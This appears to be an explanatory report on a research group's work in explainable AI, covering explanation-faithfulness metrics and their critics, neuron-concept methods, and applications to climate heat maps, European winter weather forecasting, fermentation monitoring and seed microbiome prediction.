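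In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), again with Höhne as last author, made a more ambitious attempt by proposing a single measure called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It is based on the idea that when a disturbance changes a model's behaviour, a faithful explanation should change by a corresponding amount. Earlier tests treated disturbances of equal size as if they had equal effects, but a tiny change in one part of a neural network can completely alter its behaviour, while the same change elsewhere does nothing. GEF therefore measures distances with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, and needs no threshold. The researchers applied it to images, text and tables, and to language models that explain other models' outputs.

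### Criticism from outside the lab

Other researchers agree that the field lacks a standard. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications on measuring explanation quality and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They argue that judging a heat map by its appearance cannot replace such measurement. The model and the explanation can each be sound or flawed, and appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations.

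Seth and Sankarapu (2025) are harsher in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, calling the metrics fragmented and easy to manipulate because a researcher can try different settings until a favoured method wins. They also say that Quantus has trouble matching explanations to human judgement.

The charge of manipulation is well founded, and part of the evidence comes from Höhne's own group. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2024 paper on this problem by Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström. The three also proposed a remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, which compares explanation methods across many settings of a metric instead of one. This makes it harder to make a method look better by choosing a convenient setting, although someone still has to decide which range of settings to include.

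The complaint about human judgement is less convincing against faithfulness tests, since a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look wrong to a person. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. But the complaint does point to a gap, because none of these tests measures whether an explanation helps anyone make a better decision. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, called for evaluations to include people's understanding, trust and reliance.

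A metric's score also means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is with a random explanation, but Eiras-Franco and colleagues compare each explanation with its own reverse, in which the most relevant feature becomes the least relevant. In the dog example, the difference in score is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and a difference near zero would mean that the explanation is no better than average. On a data set with ten features, the researchers could check all 3,628,800 possible rankings. Comparing with the reverse kept 85% of pairs of explanations in the right order, and matching that with random explanations took more than six of them. The method saves computing time, but any fault in the underlying metric also affects the result.

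The most serious challenge to such metrics comes from a more recent paper. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of seven large language models and found that faithfulness results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the experimenters altered the text. A gap that large can easily reverse a verdict. The finding supports the lab's long-standing warning about settings. GEF should remove this kind of dependence, since it is meant to replace separate tests for separate tasks with one measure. Comparing GEF directly with the *ICE* results would be a good test of whether it does.

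### What single neurons encode

The group also worked on the project's original aim, global explanation, by studying what individual neurons respond to. Without needing a data set, Bykov's DORA generates images that strongly activate each neuron in a layer and looks for neurons that behave unlike the rest, which may have learned an artefact such as a watermark. His INVERT describes a neuron's concept in words, without the hand-drawn object outlines that earlier methods required. Kopf's CoSy tests whether such a description is right by using an image generator to produce pictures of the concept and measuring how strongly the neuron responds to them. Because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, Kopf's PRISM (2025) allows several concepts per description. Höhne was last author on DORA and a co-author on CoSy and PRISM. The group also showed that people can manipulate some visual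 explanations of what a network has learned.

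## Potsdam: explainable AI on climate and farm data

ATB develops technology for farming, food production and the use of biological materials in industry and energy. It wants these to form a circular bioeconomy, in which the leftovers of one process become the raw material of the next. *Bildung:digital* (2024), an issue of Universität Potsdam's research magazine, describes how ATB plans to try this out on an experimental farm in Groß Kreutz. The 940-hectare farm keeps cattle, sheep and goats. ATB plans to add algae, insects, natural fibres and biochemicals, with a biogas plant to use the residues. It expected to finish the infrastructure by the end of 2026.

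Höhne wanted to connect her basic research with animal welfare and with environmental and climate protection. She also wanted to improve the AI methods used in agriculture and make their decisions more reliable. She told ATB that she first had to understand the biological processes better herself. It is less clear that farmers want AI decisions explained to them. The university magazine reports that they use few of the existing digital tools because they doubt that the investment will pay off, lack training, and face many separate products that don't cover a whole farm. It does not list opaque models as a reason.

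Three doctoral researchers and several student assistants from the UMI Lab joined ATB in January 2023, and the institute planned to add three postdocs to the department in the following months. Besides the work on seed microbes and harvest moisture, ATB's 2026 listings for the department include LeafTrackNet, which follows individual leaves in pictures of growing plants, and talks on identifying edible insects from infrared spectra and on the microbes of apples. The projects on Höhne's ATB profile cover soil fertility, peat substitutes, more diverse crops, and large image models. Animal welfare, the first topic she named in 2022, does not appear in the project names or in her most recent titles.

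### Which explanation should a climate scientist trust?

Climate researchers use heat maps to see which regions of the world a network relies on, and sometimes draw conclusions about the climate from these maps. But different methods of making the maps can give different results for the same prediction. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) sets out how a scientist might choose among them. Höhne is last author and one of two corresponding authors of the study, which a journal published in 2024.

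Bommer and colleagues reused an experiment that Labe and Barnes had published in 2021. A climate model had simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times, each time from slightly different starting conditions, producing 6,440 world maps of annual temperature. The task for a network is to identify the decade each map comes from. Bommer and colleagues trained a simple network that treats the map as a list of 13,680 values, and a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring points together.

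For a map of the year 2068, one common explanation method marked parts of the North Atlantic as evidence for the predicted decade, while another marked the same parts as evidence against it.

Explanation methods can give different results because they measure different things. Sensitivity methods, such as the gradient or the lab's own NoiseGrad, calculate how much the output would change if the temperature at a location changed. Contribution methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, calculate how much the actual temperature added to the output. Suppose the network's score for a decade rises by 0.2 for every degree above normal at one location. If the location is 2 degrees above normal, its sensitivity is 0.2 and its contribution is 0.4. If its temperature is normal, its sensitivity is still 0.2 but its contribution is 0, so it doesn't show up on the contribution map even though the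 network responds to it.

The researchers used Quantus to test nine methods on the simple network. They converted the results into a skill score, an idea from weather forecasting. A random map has a skill of 0 and a perfect result has a skill of 1. For example, if a random map gets 0.2 on a metric whose best value is 1, and a method gets 0.6, the method's skill is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

| Property | What the test checks | Skill on the simple network |
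|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the map stay similar when the input changes slightly? | All methods high, 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Does the output change when the marked points are replaced? | Contribution methods best, up to 0.6 |
| Complexity | Does the map concentrate on a few points? | Contribution methods somewhat better, at most 0.47 |
| Localisation | Do the strongest marks fall in a region chosen beforehand? | All methods low, at most 0.33 |
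| Randomisation | Does the map change when the network's weights are randomised? | 0.58 to 0.99, sensitivity methods best |

No method was best on every property, so Bommer and colleagues advised scientists to first decide which properties their question requires, then score the methods and choose one. For the simple network, they chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows evidence for and against a decade. They suggested a sensitivity method alongside it, because the two have opposite weaknesses.

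This ranking depends partly on the network, so scientists can't simply copy it. On the convolutional network, the results for faithfulness and randomisation were similar, but those for robustness, complexity and localisation changed. Another version of relevance propagation, which combines different rules for different layers, was the most robust there but less faithful. NoiseGrad, the group's own method, made explanations of the convolutional network less robust than the plain gradient did. On the simple network, adding noise did not significantly improve robustness, contrary to the lab's earlier findings.

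The faithfulness result is partly due to the tests themselves, which measure how much each point contributed to the output. Contribution methods calculate this, while sensitivity methods do not. One of the two faithfulness metrics, faithfulness correlation, had the lowest overall score when the lab tested ten metrics with MetaQuantus. But the contribution methods also ranked higher on the other metric, which replaces the most relevant points step by step and records how often the predicted decade stays the same, so the order does not depend on the weaker metric.

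Only the localisation test compared the explanations with outside knowledge. Part of the North Atlantic cools while the rest of the world warms, a recognised feature of climate change, so the researchers expected the strongest marks there. All methods scored poorly. The researchers suspected that they had chosen the wrong size or location for the region. They may be right, but the scores would also be low if the network relied on other regions. They still concluded from their chosen heat map that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic. The low scores support only the weaker claim that the region is one of several that matter. The researchers' expectation was also not fully independent, because Labe and Barnes had used relevance propagation too when they found that the region was important.

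This study was entirely about explanation, and the prediction task only supplied something to explain. Höhne states in her final report that scientists in other fields already use Quantus to check deep learning predictions against physical and ecological knowledge, but this is the project's own account. The climate applications she describes all come from her lab: this study, the forecasting study below and a tutorial for climate researchers. Marlene Kretschmer, a meteorologist, is from outside the lab, but she worked with it as a co-author of both studies. Höhne also reports that Quantus has more than 250 citations and has been used in medical imaging and satellite image analysis. With that many citations some outside use is likely, but people can cite software without running it, and download counts don't show who the users are.

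### European winter weather, weeks ahead

Ordinary weather forecasts lose most of their skill after about two weeks because small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere. Some slower processes can help forecasters predict later weeks. One is the polar vortex, a ring of strong wind high above the Arctic. When it weakens, cold spells often follow in northern Europe and Asia. Another is the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards and can affect European weather weeks later. Meteorologists call such long-distance links teleconnections.

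Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections*, tested whether neural networks can use these hints. Höhne is again the last author. The networks predicted which of four large pressure patterns would dominate the North Atlantic and Europe in each of the next six weeks, rather than predicting temperatures or rain. Two are the positive and negative phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation. The other two, Scandinavian blocking and the Atlantic ridge, are named after areas of high pressure.

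The researchers compared three networks:

- The basic network received only the patterns of the past six weeks.
- The index network also received the strength of the polar vortex and the phase of the tropical oscillation.
- The map network received weekly maps of the Arctic wind and of heat radiation over the tropics, in place of these summary figures.

They trained 100 copies of each network and tested them on the winters from 2012 to 2023. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent, weighting the four patterns equally, so guessing would score 25%. The last row shows the accuracy of the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

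| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 39 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Index network | 25 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| Map network | 28 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| ECMWF model | 66 | 46 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 29 |

The map network was far worse than the ECMWF model at first, level with it in week 4 and ahead in weeks 5 and 6. The gain came from Scandinavian blocking and the Atlantic ridge. But the lead is small, about one percentage point in week 6, which is less than the typical variation of two points among the 100 copies. The researchers tested the ECMWF model on a different period, 1980 to 2020, so some of the difference could come from the choice of winters. Even in its best weeks, the map network was right only about a third of the time.

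The comparison between the three networks is stronger evidence that the slow processes help, since accuracy four weeks ahead rose across them from 18% to 24% to 33%. It does not prove that maps are better than summary figures, because the map network's image-reading part had trained on weather maps going back to 1836, and the researchers tuned the training settings for this network and reused them for the other two. Maps alone were not enough either, since a further network built on Aurora, an existing weather model, also received them and reached only 22% in weeks 4 and 5, though Aurora had never trained on winds at that height.

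To find out what the networks had learned, Bommer and colleagues examined the weather that preceded the networks' most confident correct forecasts. Several patterns matched earlier research. A weak polar vortex came before the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, and a strong one before the positive phase. The tropical storms were in the expected position one to five weeks before the negative phase.

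However, these patterns don't show what the networks used. The basic network received no information about the polar vortex, yet a weak vortex preceded its forecasts of the negative phase too. It must have relied on something that tends to accompany a weak vortex, such as the sequence of pressure patterns. The same could be true of the map network. According to Höhne's final report, explanation methods made it possible to trace the models' decisions to known physical phenomena. The paper's claims are more cautious, and it notes that the analysis rests on statistics of the inputs, which limits what it can reveal about the networks.

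The analysis also found that confident forecasts of Scandinavian blocking tended to follow a vortex that had weakened three to nine weeks earlier and then recovered. The average of all real blocking events in the test period showed no such pattern. The pattern may be a real signal that precedes only some blocking events, or a peculiarity of the networks, and meteorologists would have to test it on other data. The forecasts did not need this analysis, but the networks' design depended on what meteorologists already knew about teleconnections.

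### From glucose to bio-waste

Bacteria can turn sugar into lactic acid, a raw material for biodegradable plastics. Pure glucose makes the process predictable, but waste is cheaper and fits a circular economy. Waste also contains many other substances, and its composition varies, so a model trained to monitor fermentation with glucose may fail with waste. Prosthesis control has the same kind of problem when muscle signals change overnight.

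Höhne and colleagues at ATB had already worked on both materials in *Digital model of biochemical reactions in lactic acid bacterial fermentation* (Arefi, Sturm and colleagues, 2024). They then worked on transferring a model from one material to the other. The preprint *Domain-Invariant Monitoring for Lactic Acid Production* (Babor, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this in its subtitle as transfer learning "using machine learning interpretation". The same group published a journal article, *Interpretable Domain Adaptation Enables Robust Lactic Acid Fermentation Monitoring from Waste*, in 2025.

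Interpretation can guide such a transfer by showing which measurements a model relies on. Suppose a model estimates lactic acid from two signals in a spectrum, one caused by the acid and one by the clear colour of a glucose solution. The second signal is useless in murky waste, so a researcher would remove it and retrain the model on the first. The word "domain-invariant" suggests that Babor and colleagues looked for signals that mean the same in both materials. Going by the titles, interpretation was part of the method rather than something added afterwards. Chemists know which parts of a spectrum lactic acid affects, so they can check the interpretation independently, which most image tasks don't allow. The titles alone don't show whether the group made that check or how much interpretation improved the monitoring.

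### Predicting the bacteria of a seed

Seeds carry bacteria that can affect the plant's health and growth, and closely related plants often carry similar ones. In *Predicting the seed microbiome using phylogeny-driven machine learning* (2026), Herbinger, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, including Höhne, asked whether a plant's DNA is enough to predict its seed bacteria. They combined 1,151 seed samples from many earlier studies, covering 61 plant species. Of 11,739 bacterial groups, they kept the 372 whose abundance was reasonably consistent within at least one plant species. These made up about 65% of the bacterial DNA readings.

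The most accurate of their three models was also the simplest. It compares one stretch of DNA between plants and counts the share of positions that differ, so two mismatches in ten letters give a distance of 0.2. To predict the bacteria of a new plant, it finds the nearest relatives in the data and averages their bacterial communities. The researchers left out each species in turn, predicted its bacteria from the other 60 and compared the result with the measured values. The error ranges from 0 for identical communities to 1 for completely different ones.

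The average error was 0.276, compared with 0.418 when predicting the average of all other species and 0.312 when predicting the average of the plant's own family or group. Randomly reassigning the DNA sequences among the plants raised the error to 0.456. Information about relatedness therefore improves the predictions, even compared with knowing only the plant's family.

The average error was 0.176 for the cabbage and grass families, which supplied 39 of the 61 species, and 0.452 for the other species, so the method is of little use for a plant without close relatives in the data. Eighteen of the 24 grasses were types of rice or wild relatives of rice, and without them the error for grasses rose from 0.179 to 0.242.

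Another difficulty is that the data came from several earlier studies, and the laboratories had collected and cleaned the seeds in different ways. If the same laboratory handled many of the rice species, some of the similarity between their bacteria could come from the handling instead of the plants' ancestry. Randomly reassigning the DNA would not reveal this, because it breaks the bacteria's link to both the plants' ancestry and the laboratory. A better test would be to predict the bacteria of species from a laboratory whose samples were not used to train the model.

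Each prediction from Herbinger and colleagues' model is an average of a few known plants. A biologist can look up which plants the model used and judge whether they are sensible relatives, so the researchers did not need a separate explanation method.
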